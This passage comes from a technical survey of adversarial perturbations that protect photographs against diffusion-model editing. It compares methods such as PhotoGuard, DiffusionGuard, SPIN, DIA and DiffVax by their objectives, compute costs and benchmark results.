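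On an RTX A4000, 10 iterations took 1.8 seconds, 40 took 6.3 seconds and 1,000 took 167 seconds. Liang and colleagues then taught a model a new word from the protected pictures and compared the model's output with those pictures. The FID was 54 without protection, 123 after 10 iterations, 186 after 40 and 212 after 1,000, so the first 40 iterations produced most of the effect. These tests measured only imitation, and the paper gives just example pictures for image-to-image editing.

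The semantic attack in *Distraction is All You Need* targets cross-attention. The protector names the content to protect, such as "woman", and the attack finds the region $R$ where the denoiser responds strongly to that word in the clean picture. It then weakens the response there:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\|\operatorname{Att}(R\odot(x+\delta),\,c_a)\|_1$$

Here $c_a$ is the word's text vector and $\operatorname{Att}$ adds up the attention maps from the denoiser's layers. Each iteration adds noise to the picture at ten levels, runs the denoiser once at each, and averages the ten gradients. No gradient passes from one level to another, so the software can discard each level's activations before starting the next. The paper reports that this attack uses nearly half the memory of the whole-process attack.

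The semantic attack, using perturbations made on Stable Diffusion 1.4, lowered PSNR on that model to 15.1 decibels, compared with 18.3 for a ten-step whole-process attack and 18.8 for the encoder attack. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, perturbations made on 1.4 gave scores of 18.1, 19.4 and 18.6, respectively. The test used 150 generated images of only three kinds of object, and later tests found a smaller advantage for the semantic attack. On Stable Diffusion 3, Dong and colleagues measured success rates of 70% for the semantic attack and 67% for the whole-process attack with the original instruction, and 48% for both with new instructions.

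*Dual Attention Guided Defense Against Malicious Edits* extends the semantic attack by also strengthening attention outside the region and pushing apart the denoiser's noise estimates for the clean and protected pictures. With new instructions on InstructPix2Pix, its PSNR was 15.0, compared with 15.9 for the whole-process attack and 15.7 for the encoder attack. Its perturbations were slightly larger than the whole-process attack's, at about 4.7 brightness levels compared with 4.0, which may explain part of the difference.

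DDD, the inpainting attack by Son and colleagues, uses the denoiser's self-attention features $H$. It works near noise level 720, on a scale where 1,000 is almost pure noise, because they found those features most vulnerable there. The attack moves the features away from their average $\phi$ for the clean picture:

$$\max_{\delta}\;\|\phi - H(x+\delta)\|_2^2$$

Son and colleagues report that DDD took under 6 minutes and 16 GB of memory, while PhotoGuard's four-step whole-process attack took 19 minutes and 25 GB. On 381 picture-prompt pairs, DDD's LPIPS was 0.50 and PhotoGuard's was 0.43.

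In the same test, unprotected edits had an average CLIP similarity of 0.258 to their prompts. DDD lowered it to 0.244, but PhotoGuard raised it to 0.278, the opposite of what Salman and colleagues had found. DDD's benefit also depended on the model. When perturbations made on Stable Diffusion 1.5 were tested on an inpainting editor based on version 2.0, edits of DDD-protected images scored 0.274, above the unprotected score of 0.260.

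Dong and colleagues proposed SIFM, which averages features from several of the denoiser's layers into one array, $\phi_t$, at each of several noise levels. It shrinks the protected picture's features and also moves them away from those of the clean picture:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\frac{1}{|\mathcal T|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal T}\Big(\|\phi_t(x+\delta)\|_1-\lambda\,\operatorname{Dist}\big(\phi_t(x+\delta),\phi_t(x)\big)\Big)$$

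$\mathcal T$ is the set of noise levels. As in the semantic attack, each gradient passes through one denoiser call. SIFM's success rate on Stable Diffusion 3 was 79% with the original instruction and 65% with new ones, 12 and 17 points above the whole-process attack. It also transferred better between models. Its perturbations made on InstructPix2Pix succeeded on Stable Diffusion 3 in 49% of cases, against 31% for the whole-process attack and 37% for the encoder attack. From Stable Diffusion 3 to InstructPix2Pix, the rates were 62% for SIFM, 52% for the whole-process attack and 51% for the encoder attack.

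### Attacking the first denoising step

An inpainting model receives the preserved part of the photograph through extra input channels. *DiffusionGuard* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports that, as a result, the model draws the preserved face in detail at the first step, whereas an ordinary text-to-image model forms rough outlines before details. The paper attributes this to training, which rewards the model for copying the preserved region.

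Their method, presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, therefore attacks only the first noise estimate:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\|\hat n(z_T,\,T;\,x+\delta,\,M)\|_2^2$$

The starting latent $z_T$ is pure noise, and the prompt is empty. A good noise estimate would be close to $z_T$, so making the estimate much larger forces it to be wrong. Because $a_T$ is close to zero at this noise level, a small error $e$ in the estimate changes the guess at the clean latent by a large amount, $-(b_T/a_T)\,e$. The gradient passes through one denoiser call and the encoder. Each iteration also moves the edge of the mask inwards by random amounts, to prepare for masks the forger might draw.

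Choi and colleagues gave each method 90 seconds on an H100 GPU, making this one of the few comparisons at equal computing time. They used 42 pictures with five masks and ten prompts each, for a total of 2,100 edits. The optimisation used only one of the five masks for each picture.

| Protection | PSNR, original mask | CLIP, original mask | PSNR, new masks | CLIP, new masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
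| None | – | 30.15 | – | 30.72 |
| PhotoGuard, whole-process | 12.87 | 27.89 | 14.53 | 30.30 |
| AdvDM | 13.62 | 30.04 | 13.37 | 30.97 |
| DiffusionGuard | 12.60 | 26.55 | 13.19 | 29.05 |

With the original mask, DiffusionGuard changed the edits only slightly more than the whole-process attack did, but it reduced their match with the prompt by 3.6 points, compared with 2.3 for the whole-process attack. With new masks, the whole-process attack lost most of its effect on prompt match, while DiffusionGuard kept nearly half of its effect. DiffusionGuard needed 11 seconds to reach the PSNR that the whole-process attack reached in 90 seconds.

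Part of this advantage comes from varying the mask, which a whole-process attack could do too, so Choi and colleagues also compared the loss functions with one fixed mask. The first-step loss still did better on most metrics than AdvDM's loss and PhotoGuard's loss on the finished picture. For inpainting, this is good evidence that a protector with limited time gains more from many quick iterations on the first step than from fewer iterations on the whole edit.

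The paper also describes DiffusionGuard with a budget of 6/255 as similar to PhotoGuard with 16/255. This holds for new masks, where their PSNRs were 14.79 and 14.53. With the original mask, the PSNRs were 13.63 and 12.87, and DiffusionGuard needed a budget of 12/255 to match PhotoGuard.

### How SPIN predicts the finished edit

SPIN, introduced by Gu and colleagues in October 2026, keeps the whole-process attack's aim of changing the finished edit but replaces most of the denoising chain with a prediction. Before the optimisation, it runs one complete edit of the clean picture and saves the final latent, $z_{\text{ref}}$. Each of the 20 iterations then does the following:

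1. Encode the protected picture and run a short opening part of the edit.
2. Take one more denoising step in $K = 4$ versions with different random noise, which gives four neighbouring latents.
3. Run the denoiser on each neighbour and predict its clean latent in one step.
4. Measure how far the predictions are from $z_{\text{ref}}$, pass the gradient back to the pixels, and update the perturbation.

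The prediction $\tilde z_0$ is the editor's usual estimate of the clean latent, $(z_t-b_t\hat n)/a_t$ for InstructPix2Pix and $z_t-t\,\hat v$ for Stable Diffusion 3.

SPIN then maximises the average cosine distance:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(1-\frac{\langle\tilde z_0^{(k)},z_{\text{ref}}\rangle}{\|\tilde z_0^{(k)}\|_2\,\|z_{\text{ref}}\|_2}\right)$$

Cosine distance ignores the latent's overall size, so the attack gains nothing by just scaling all its values up or down.

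InstructPix2Pix's sampler already adds random noise between steps, and SPIN doubles its size to spread the neighbours further apart. Stable Diffusion 3 normally samples without added noise, so SPIN needs a new step for it:

$$z^{(k)}=z+\Big(\hat v+\frac{g^2}{2t}\,\hat n\Big)\Delta t+g\sqrt{-\Delta t}\;\xi_k,\qquad \hat n=z+(1-t)\hat v$$

Here $\Delta t$ is negative because the noise level falls, $\xi_k$ is the fresh noise, and $g$ sets its strength. The term with $\hat n$ removes some of the existing noise to offset the fresh noise. With an exact model and very small steps, the latents at each noise level would have the same distribution as in normal sampling.

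The gradient path ends at the predictions, so it leaves out the decoder and all later denoising steps. In the published settings, it still passes through three denoiser calls in a row, one each for the opening part, the branching step and the prediction. That is only one fewer than in PhotoGuard's original four-step attack. PhotoGuard covers the whole range of noise levels in four large jumps, whereas SPIN takes two steps of the editor's normal size and then jumps to the end. SPIN's results show that a protector can do without most of the chain, but not that gradients through successive steps are useless.

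### Whether later steps repair the damage

Gu and colleagues object to many earlier surrogates because later denoising may weaken a change in an intermediate latent or feature. Suppose a perturbation shifts the noisy latent $z_t$ by $\Delta$. If the denoiser treats the whole shift as noise, its noise estimate changes by $\Delta/b_t$, and its guess at the clean latent changes by

$$\frac{\Delta-b_t\,(\Delta/b_t)}{a_t}=0$$

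When an attack shifts $z_t$ by $\Delta$ and the denoiser's noise estimate stays the same, its guess of the clean latent moves by $\Delta/a_t$. If the noise estimate instead changes enough to cancel the shift, the guess stays the same and the attack may do no damage. An objective that measures only the shift in $z_t$ rewards both outcomes equally, while SPIN's objective rewards only shifts that move the guess.

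The prediction could still miss repairs in later steps. In an ideal case, it would not. For a perfectly trained denoiser without guidance, the one-step prediction is the average of all the clean latents that the current noisy latent could have come from. If the sampler is also random and exact, then for any later, lower noise level $s$,

$$\mathbb E\big[\tilde z_0(z_s)\mid z_t\big]=\tilde z_0(z_t)$$

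Individual runs may move the prediction in different directions, but the movements cancel on average, so if a perturbation shifts the early prediction by 5 units, it also shifts the average final latent by 5 units.

Real editors don't meet these conditions. They use guidance, and an adversarial perturbation may cause errors that make the denoiser's prediction a poor estimate of the average edit. An average can also hide differences between edits. If half the possible edits put a bride on the left and half put her on the right, the prediction contains a faint bride on each side, which matches neither edit.

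Gu and colleagues therefore also measured the final latents after complete edits. On Stable Diffusion 3, their average cosine distance from the clean edit was 0.31 with SPIN and 0.06 with random noise. On InstructPix2Pix, the distances were 0.76 and 0.10. The later steps did not undo the damage. The experiment does not show that predicting the clean latent was necessary, because Gu and colleagues did not test a version of SPIN that maximises the change in the intermediate latent instead.

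AdvDM's results also suggest that the objection applies more to some earlier methods than to others. AdvDM raises the denoising error, which at any given noise level is proportional to the gap between the latent and the denoiser's estimate of it, so AdvDM also acts on a one-step prediction. Unlike SPIN, it measures distance from the protected picture's own latent and starts from a noised photograph instead of a latent from an actual edit.

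### SPIN's scores and ablations

The table gives results from Gu and colleagues' test on Stable Diffusion 3, which used the 500 pictures and separate test instructions described earlier. The second column counts the denoiser calls the gradient passes through in sequence. A dash marks a figure the paper doesn't give.

| Method | Calls in sequence | ISR, original instruction | ISR, new instructions | LPIPS, new instructions | Time per picture |
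|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, encoder | 0 | 58% | 67% | 0.301 | 8.4 s |
| PhotoGuard, whole-process | – | 66% | 64% | 0.299 | 311.0 s |
| Semantic attack | 1 | 68% | 58% | 0.466 | – |
| AdvDM | 1 | 84% | 68% | 0.522 | 14.9 s |
| SIFM | 1 | 82% | 69% | 0.485 | 19.3 s |
| SPIN | 3 | 90% | 85% | 0.570 | 16.0 s |

SPIN had the highest success rates and ran about 19 times as fast as the whole-process attack. On InstructPix2Pix, its success rate was 94% with the original instruction and 91% with new ones. The next best method, SIFM, reached 91% and 85%.

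Under new instructions, SPIN's lead over the encoder attack is smaller on the similarity metrics than in success rate. On InstructPix2Pix, SPIN's PSNR rose from 10.9 to 14.1 decibels when the instruction changed, so it lost much of its effect, as the whole-process attack did. The encoder attack's PSNR with new instructions was 14.4 decibels, and the LPIPS scores were nearly equal, at 0.554 for SPIN and 0.549 for the encoder attack. SPIN's 9-point lead in success rate therefore depends on the judge models detecting failures that these metrics don't capture.

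Gu and colleagues varied the number of neighbours $K$. The table shows PSNR, where lower is better, and the time per picture.

| K | SD 3: original | SD 3: new | SD 3: time | InstructPix2Pix: original | InstructPix2Pix: new | InstructPix2Pix: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.95 | 14.57 | 10.5 s | 11.24 | 15.51 | 5.6 s |
| 2 | 10.99 | 14.01 | 12.7 s | 10.88 | 14.36 | 7.4 s |
| 4 | 11.20 | 13.95 | 16.0 s | 10.93 | 14.13 | 10.6 s |
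| 8 | 10.94 | 13.96 | 27.1 s | 10.41 | 14.53 | 21.0 s |

Most of the gain from adding neighbours comes from the second one. On Stable Diffusion 3, two neighbours did about as well as four by PSNR and took a fifth less time. A single neighbour was already strong, so most of SPIN's effect comes from the prediction rather than the branching. One prediction without any added noise gave a PSNR of 11.70 on Stable Diffusion 3.

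Branching later in the edit gives a one-step prediction that is closer to the finished picture, but the neighbours are more alike and their final pictures stay closer to the clean edit. In a separate experiment, Gu and colleagues changed the latent directly during editing to push the result away from the clean edit, and earlier changes had larger effects. Both findings favour branching early, but neither experiment compared perturbations optimised at different branch positions, so the best position for protection remains uncertain.

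### Matching a target or moving away

AdvDM had a success rate of 84% on Stable Diffusion 3, compared with 66% for the whole-process attack, even though AdvDM is a simple method and its objective doesn't include the finished edit, which the whole-process attack targets directly. These rates may be based on few edits, but AdvDM also did better on LPIPS, by 0.54 to 0.39 with the original instruction and by 0.52 to 0.30 with new ones.

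One likely reason is that AdvDM has no target to match. Suppose a perturbation can move the edit 1 unit towards a grey target or 10 units in another direction. A targeted attack moves the edit 1 unit, while an attack that maximises change moves it 10. With only 20 iterations and a budget of 8/255, the whole-process attack may be unable to bring the edit close to plain grey, and it then uses those iterations and that budget in a direction where it can make little progress.

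The comparison doesn't isolate this effect, because AdvDM also has a much shorter gradient path. AdvDM also doesn't lead in every setting. On InstructPix2Pix with the original instruction, the whole-process attack changed the edits more, with a PSNR of 13.2 against 15.4 and an LPIPS of 0.51 against 0.44, and the success rates were almost equal at 83% and 85%. Running SPIN twice and changing only the objective would isolate the effect. One run would move the predictions away from the clean edit, and the other would move them towards a grey latent.

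An untargeted attack can also replace one convincing picture with another, as seems to have happened in the inpainting test by Choi and colleagues. With new masks, AdvDM changed the edits more than the whole-process attack did, but the AdvDM edits matched their prompts slightly better than edits of unprotected images.

DDD offers the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because Son and colleagues used the same features for its targeted and untargeted versions. The targeted versions often failed. In their targeted example, the edit departed from the prompt but left the requested Eiffel Tower intact.

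Dong and colleagues' tests of SIFM's two terms suggest the opposite. Shrinking the features amounts to matching a target of zero, while the distance term has no target. On Stable Diffusion 3, the shrinking term alone had a 73% success rate and a PSNR of 16.4, compared with 66% and 18.2 for the distance term alone. Each success rate comes from 100 edits, so the 7-point gap could be chance, but the targeted term also did better on PSNR. A target may work well if small changes to the photograph can bring the model close to it, which is probably easier for weak features than for a blank grey picture.

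A target also helps when a forger trains a model on several protected pictures. Zheng and colleagues use a fixed pattern as the target, so every protected picture pushes the model towards the same error, which it learns to reproduce. An editor processes each photograph separately without learning from it, so this consistency should matter less. In Dong and colleagues' editing test on InstructPix2Pix, the method succeeded 68% of the time with the original instruction and 44% with new ones, compared with 69% and 55% for the whole-process attack.

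## Methods that keep the full chain and lower its cost

Surrogate objectives save time by leaving out most of the denoising chain, but a protector can also keep the chain and save time or memory in other ways. DIA (DDIM Inversion Attack; Hong et al., ICCV 2025) uses ten large denoising steps, little memory and few iterations. DiffVax (Ozden et al., ICLR 2026) moves nearly all the computation into a single training run.

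### Attacking the path from picture to noise

DIA targets editors that invert a photograph to a noise latent and then denoise that latent under a new prompt. These editors need a latent that would regenerate the photograph faithfully, and DIA tries to corrupt that latent.

Let $\operatorname{inv}(x)$ be the noise latent that the editor obtains by encoding and inverting picture $x$, and let $\operatorname{gen}$ be the process that regenerates a picture from such a latent. The first version, DIA-PT, maximises the distance between the two ends of the inversion path:

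$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\|\operatorname{inv}(x+\delta)-\mathcal{E}(x+\delta)\|_2^2$$

The second version, DIA-R, also runs the return journey and maximises the reconstruction error:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\|\operatorname{gen}(\operatorname{inv}(x+\delta))-(x+\delta)\|_2^2$$

Inversion is slightly inaccurate even for a clean photograph, and DIA-R looks for a perturbation that makes the errors as large as possible.

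Neither of DIA's objectives contains the forger's new prompt or a mask, and deterministic inversion uses no random noise. DIA therefore avoids most of the guesses that weaken PhotoGuard's whole-process attack. It still requires a guess at the number of denoising steps.

Hong and colleagues also tested a variant, DIA-MT, that measures only what the denoiser adds along the path. It replaces $\mathcal{E}(x+\delta)$ in the first objective with the scaled-down $a_T\,\mathcal{E}(x+\delta)$. Because $a_T$ is close to zero, DIA-MT mostly rewards noise latents with larger values, whereas DIA-PT also rewards latents that point away from the picture. This may be why DIA-MT did much less damage in their tests.

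### Memory and time

DIA computes its gradient with step-by-step vector-Jacobian products, so it stores only one step's activations at a time. DIA-PT takes ten steps towards the noise, and DIA-R adds ten steps back. In DIA-PT's loss, the software treats the image's own latent as a constant, so the gradient reaches the pixels only through the inversion path.

DIA-PT takes about 40 seconds per picture and DIA-R about 1 minute 50 seconds, on a GPU that Hong and colleagues don't name. The attacks use 6 to 7 GB of memory, close to the 6.5 GB that Lee and colleagues measured for the encoder attack and far below the 31 GB they measured for the whole-process attack. DIA's results confirm that computing gradients step by step removes the memory obstacle in practice.

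DIA finishes sooner than Lee and colleagues' whole-process attack because it runs only 20 iterations. Its iterations are no faster, at about 2 seconds each for DIA-PT and 5.5 seconds for DIA-R, compared with 2.1 seconds for Lee and colleagues' attack. With the 200 iterations that Salman and colleagues used, DIA-R would take about 18 minutes.

In Hong and colleagues' results, PSNR still fell by about 0.5 decibels between 15 and 20 iterations for each version. This suggests that neither version had fully converged by 20 iterations, although the paper states that both had. Longer runs would probably give stronger protection.

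### Results on nine editors

The main test used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the 700 pictures of PIE-Bench, a benchmark for editing methods. Hong and colleagues tested nine pairings of four inversion methods with several editing methods. Every attack had a budget of 0.05. DIA ran for 20 iterations, while AdvDM and PhotoGuard ran for 60. The version of PhotoGuard used here and PID, another baseline, attack only the encoder.

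PIE-Bench marks the region that each edit should change. The similarity scores below compare the rest of the edited picture with the original, so they measure damage to the background. Earlier sections used PSNR to compare two edits, so those values can't be compared with these.

| Average over nine pairings | PSNR (lower is stronger) | LPIPS (higher is stronger) | SSIM (lower is stronger) |
|---|---|---|---|
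| No protection | 24.38 | 0.091 | 0.812 |
| PhotoGuard, encoder | 19.65 | 0.262 | 0.658 |
| AdvDM | 19.63 | 0.284 | 0.593 |
| PID | 20.03 | 0.288 | 0.621 |
| DIA-MT | 22.04 | – | 0.686 |
| DIA-PT | 18.22 | 0.341 | 0.565 |
| DIA-R | 16.31 | 0.294 | 0.590 |

DIA-R beat PhotoGuard's encoder attack by 3.3 decibels with a third of the iterations. A larger perturbation doesn't seem to explain the lead, because Hong and colleagues found DIA-R's changes to the photograph nearly as hard to notice as those made by Glaze, a method designed to keep its changes subtle.

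The averages hide large differences between editors. The next table gives the CLIP similarity between each edit and its prompt. A lower score means stronger protection.

| Inversion | Editing method | Unprotected | PhotoGuard, encoder | PID | DIA-PT | DIA-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM | DDIM | 25.7 | 24.6 | 21.2 | 23.5 | 23.5 |
| DDIM | MasaCtrl | 25.0 | 22.9 | 23.8 | 18.3 | 19.3 |
| DDIM | PnP | 26.1 | 24.7 | 25.7 | 20.8 | 18.4 |
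| DDIM | Prompt-to-Prompt | 25.9 | 25.9 | 26.0 | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| Null-text | Prompt-to-Prompt | 25.6 | 24.0 | 24.9 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Null-text | Proximal-Guidance | 24.8 | 22.8 | 23.7 | 20.0 | 18.7 |
| Negative-prompt | Prompt-to-Prompt | 25.5 | 21.7 | 23.2 | 17.5 | 15.1 |
| Negative-prompt | Proximal-Guidance | 25.2 | 21.3 | 22.9 | 17.4 | 14.9 |
| Direct | Prompt-to-Prompt | 25.8 | 26.0 | 26.9 | 26.1 | 26.3 |

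One of the two DIA versions had the lowest score in six of the nine pairings. Plain DDIM editing was an exception, even though it is the editor closest to the process DIA differentiates through. PID, which does not use the denoiser at all, had the lowest score there by 2.3 points.

No method in this comparison worked against Prompt-to-Prompt, which reuses attention maps from one run in another, when the forger combined it with DDIM inversion or Direct Inversion. With DDIM inversion, the editor often loses the original picture even without protection, so a perturbation can do little further damage. Direct Inversion is a more serious problem because it records the gap between the inversion and reconstruction paths and uses it to correct the edit. This correction removes the kind of errors that DIA builds up along the path, so a forger could defeat the attack by switching to a better inversion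 method.

### How the number of steps affects DIA

DIA's lead over PhotoGuard doesn't prove that differentiating through the chain helps. DIA maximises a distance while PhotoGuard aims at a target, and Hong and colleagues didn't test PhotoGuard's whole-process attack. A more controlled experiment changed only the number of steps in DIA's path:

| Steps in each direction | DIA-PT: PSNR | DIA-PT: CLIP | DIA-R: PSNR | DIA-R: CLIP |
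|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21.1 | 25.6 | 19.7 | 24.3 |
| 10 | 18.8 | 23.5 | 18.8 | 23.5 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 24.1 | 17.6 | 22.1 |

DIA-R kept improving even when its gradient passed through 40 steps in total, which suggests that long gradient products are not always too unreliable to use. DIA-PT was best at ten steps and then weakened, so the best length depends on the objective. Doubling the path roughly doubles the time, which would bring DIA-R to more than three and a half minutes per picture.

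The forger chooses the number of steps too. Hong and colleagues made perturbations with ten-step paths and then edited 140 pictures with 20, 50 or 1,000 steps, using plain DDIM editing:

| Forger's steps | PSNR: unprotected | PSNR: PhotoGuard, encoder | PSNR: DIA-PT | PSNR: DIA-R | CLIP: unprotected | CLIP: PhotoGuard, encoder | CLIP: DIA-PT | CLIP: DIA-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25.64 | 20.01 | 17.18 | 17.50 | 25.2 | 22.2 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
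| 50 | 24.77 | 19.50 | 19.01 | 19.23 | 25.6 | 23.8 | 23.1 | 23.0 |
| 1,000 | 23.95 | 19.52 | 20.19 | 19.87 | 25.8 | 24.4 | 24.2 | 24.3 |

DIA-R lowered PSNR by 8.1 decibels relative to unprotected edits when the forger used 20 steps, but by only 4.1 at 1,000 steps. The encoder attack's effect shrank much less, from 5.6 to 4.4 decibels, so at 1,000 steps it was stronger than both versions of DIA on this metric. Hong and colleagues suggest that smaller steps give the denoiser more opportunity to repair the damage. A mismatch between the protector's ten steps and the forger's 1,000 could also contribute, and it would affect only attacks that use the chain.

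DIA is a different attack from PhotoGuard, but its results are relevant to PhotoGuard's four-step chain because they show that a perturbation made with a short chain can lose half its effect against a long one. Even at 50 steps, a common setting, DIA-R outperformed the encoder attack by only 0.3 decibels on plain DDIM editing.

### Transfer and image processing

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that DIA transfers imperfectly to other models. They protected pictures using Stable Diffusion 1.4, then edited them with versions 2.0 and 2.1. DIA-R lowered PSNR by 5.1 decibels on version 1.4, 3.2 on version 2.0 and 2.7 on version 2.1. DIA-PT lowered it by 5.1, 2.2 and 2.5 decibels, respectively. These models have nearly the same encoder, so editors with unrelated encoders would be a harder test. The experiment did not compare DIA with other protection methods.

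DIA-R withstood light compression better than PhotoGuard, the encoder attack. After JPEG compression at quality 90, CLIP similarity was 23.7 for DIA-R and 25.7 for PhotoGuard, the same as for unprotected pictures. At quality 70, DIA-R's score rose to 25.0. A stronger treatment, adding noise and then enlarging the picture with a diffusion model, removed nearly all the protection from every method.

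### Training a network to write the perturbation

DiffVax uses a neural network, $h_\theta$, that takes a photograph and outputs a perturbation for it. Ozden and colleagues trained the network on 800 pictures of people, each with two prompts that changed the background. If $M$ marks the area that the forger repaints, the training loss is

$$L=\frac{\alpha}{|1-M|}\,\|(1-M)\odot\delta\|_1+\frac{1}{|M|}\,\|M\odot f(x+\delta;\,c,\,M)\|_1,\qquad \delta=h_\theta(x)$$

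Here $|M|$ is the size of the repainted area and $\alpha = 4$. The first term replaces a fixed budget as the way to keep the perturbation faint. The second pushes the repainted area of the finished edit towards zeros, a flat fill much like PhotoGuard's grey target.

The training loss does run through the editing chain. The gradient passes from the finished edit back through Stable Diffusion to the perturbation, as in a whole-process attack, and then continues into the network's weights:

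$$\nabla_\theta L=\Big(\frac{\partial\delta}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\delta L$$

The published algorithm calls the editor a "black-box" model, but this update requires its gradients.

Ozden and colleagues don't state how many denoising steps they used to train DiffVax, but the training speed suggests very few. Training took about 22 hours on one A100 GPU and went through the 800 pictures 350 times, or 0.28 seconds per picture on each pass. A single iteration of Lee and colleagues' whole-process attack took more than seven times as long. Batches of five pictures and 16-bit numbers would explain part of the difference, but DiffVax probably also truncates the chain or the backward pass.

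### The speed-up and the break-even point

Once trained, the network protects a picture in 0.07 seconds using 5.5 GiB of memory. Ozden and colleagues claim a speed-up of 250,000 times but don't show how they calculated it. Their per-picture measurements give much smaller ratios. PhotoGuard's whole-process attack took about 13,000 times as long as the network, its encoder attack about 3,000 times and DiffusionGuard about 1,900 times.

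The claim is closer to the result for video. For four clips of 64 frames each, the whole-process attack took 64 hours and DiffVax took 0.739 seconds, a ratio of about 312,000. DiffVax therefore took about 3 milliseconds per frame rather than 70, probably because the network processed many frames together. The whole-process attack took about 900 seconds per frame, the same as for single pictures.

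None of these ratios includes the 22 hours of training, or 79,200 seconds. If another method takes $t$ seconds per picture, training pays for itself after

$$N=\frac{79{,}200}{t-0.07}$$

pictures. The answer depends heavily on the alternative:

| Alternative and source of its timing | Seconds per picture | Pictures to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-process attack, Ozden and colleagues | 911.6 | 87 |
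| Whole-process attack, Lee and colleagues | 212.5 | 373 |
| Encoder attack, Ozden and colleagues | 207.0 | 383 |
| DiffusionGuard, Ozden and colleagues | 131.1 | 605 |
| SPIN, Gu and colleagues | 16.0 | About 5,000 |
| Encoder attack, Lee and colleagues | 8.0 | About 10,000 |

The timings come from different GPUs, so the figures are approximate. Compared with a whole-process attack, DiffVax saves enough time per image to make up for its training time after relatively few images. Compared with a fast encoder attack, it needs many more. A photo agency with 10,000 pictures would need about a day of GPU time with either DiffVax or the fast encoder attack.

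Training a network for another editor would take another 22 hours. But developers could train one network and distribute it, and someone with 20 photographs would then need to run only the 0.07-second passes.

### How strongly DiffVax protects

Ozden and colleagues tested DiffVax on inpainting with 75 pictures not used to train the network. Lower values mean stronger protection in the first four score columns. The last column shows how closely the protected picture resembles the original, and higher is better.

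| Method | SSIM | PSNR | FSIM | CLIP | SSIM with original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.585 | 16.40 | 0.458 | 31.6 | 0.903 |
| PhotoGuard, encoder | 0.565 | 15.63 | 0.408 | 30.9 | 0.956 |
| PhotoGuard, whole-process | 0.523 | 14.92 | 0.379 | 29.3 | 0.979 |
| DiffusionGuard | 0.556 | 14.71 | 0.386 | 27.1 | 0.966 |
| DiffVax | 0.526 | 14.32 | 0.362 | 24.2 | 0.989 |

Edits matched the prompt far less closely with DiffVax than with the other methods, and its perturbation was the least visible. In a survey, 67 people ranked edits by how poorly they matched the prompt, and DiffVax had an average rank of 1.64, where 1 is the strongest protection.

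The same test is further evidence for the whole-process attack in inpainting. It beat the encoder attack on all four edit scores while changing the photograph less, and people also ranked it higher (2.63 against 3.33, where lower is better). These results agree with the 2023 experiment by Salman and colleagues but differ from the near-ties in image-to-image editing.

The whole-process attack's main weakness is its tendency to overfit to one instruction. A smaller experiment suggests that using several instructions prevents this, at least for prompts that all change the background. Ozden and colleagues trained DiffVax on a single picture with 100 prompts, and repeated this for three pictures. The perturbations worked almost equally well with 75 of those prompts and with 75 new ones. Training this way amounts to a whole-process attack averaged over many instructions. Gu and colleagues and Dong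 and colleagues did not include such an attack in their comparisons.

DiffVax also weakened less than the whole-process attack when the forger changed the number of steps. Going from 10 to 40 steps raised its CLIP score from 23.0 to 24.1, while the whole-process attack's rose from 26.5 to 29.7. When Ozden and colleagues edited the pictures with Stable Diffusion 2.0 instead of 1.5, the scores were 27.7 for DiffVax and 32.0 for the whole-process attack. After JPEG compression with a ratio of 0.75, they were 26.1 and 32.5. Ozden and colleagues attribute DiffVax's resistance to compression to the smoother patterns that their network produces.

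In a less favourable outside test, Lee and colleagues used DiffusionGuard's benchmark of real photographs to compare DiffVax with methods that optimise each inpainting perturbation separately. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DiffVax had a PSNR of 15.6 and an LPIPS of 0.49, against 15.8 and 0.55 for DiffusionGuard. AdvPaint, which disturbs the denoiser's attention layers, was much stronger than either, with a PSNR of 12.7 and an LPIPS of 0.66, but took 183 seconds per image. On FLUX, a newer transformer model, DiffVax had the lowest PSNR of the three, at 18.6, against 20.7 for AdvPaint and 23.3 for DiffusionGuard.

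DiffVax is less effective on pictures with many small objects, and in one example a forger still turned a group of birds into parrots. Protection made for a whole body can fail if the forger keeps only a small area, such as the face. The perturbation can also become visible in smooth parts of a picture.

### One perturbation for every picture

The universal perturbation by Lee and colleagues is the limiting case of paying once. Protecting a photograph means adding a fixed pattern to it, which takes almost no time and needs neither a GPU nor a neural network. Unlike DiffVax, this method doesn't train through the chain. It runs the denoiser separately at five noise levels and minimises

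$$\mathbb{E}_{x,c}\sum_{\ell}\Big(\|A_\ell(x+\delta,c_{\text{targ}})-A_\ell(x_{\text{targ}},c_{\text{targ}})\|_2^2-\|A_\ell(x+\delta,c)-A_\ell(x,c)\|_2^2\Big)$$

where $A_\ell$ is the output of cross-attention layer $\ell$, and $c$ and $c_{\text{targ}}$ are prompts for the source and target pictures. The first term pulls every photograph towards the target, and the second weakens its original content.

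Training ran through 10,000 captioned pictures 20 times, for 200,000 updates. Lee and colleagues don't report how long this took, but it would be about 31 hours if each update took 0.56 seconds, as one iteration of the related semantic attack did in their tests. Far less training may be enough. A perturbation trained on only 100 pictures, which would take about 19 minutes at the same speed, had a PSNR of 14.5 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, slightly better (lower) than either PhotoGuard attack. The full version reached 14.2, with a budget of 10/255 against PhotoGuard's 16/255.

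A shared pattern has weaknesses that separate perturbations avoid. It can fail when the photograph already resembles the target, such as a bear photograph with a tiger target, although the protector can switch to another target. It is also less reliable against inpainting when the repainted area is very large or very small. A forger who has both the clean and protected versions of one photograph can also estimate the pattern by subtracting one from the other, then remove it from every other picture that carries it. Lee and colleagues argue that protectors can make this harder by using many patterns, since training with different target pictures gives different perturbations even for the same concept.
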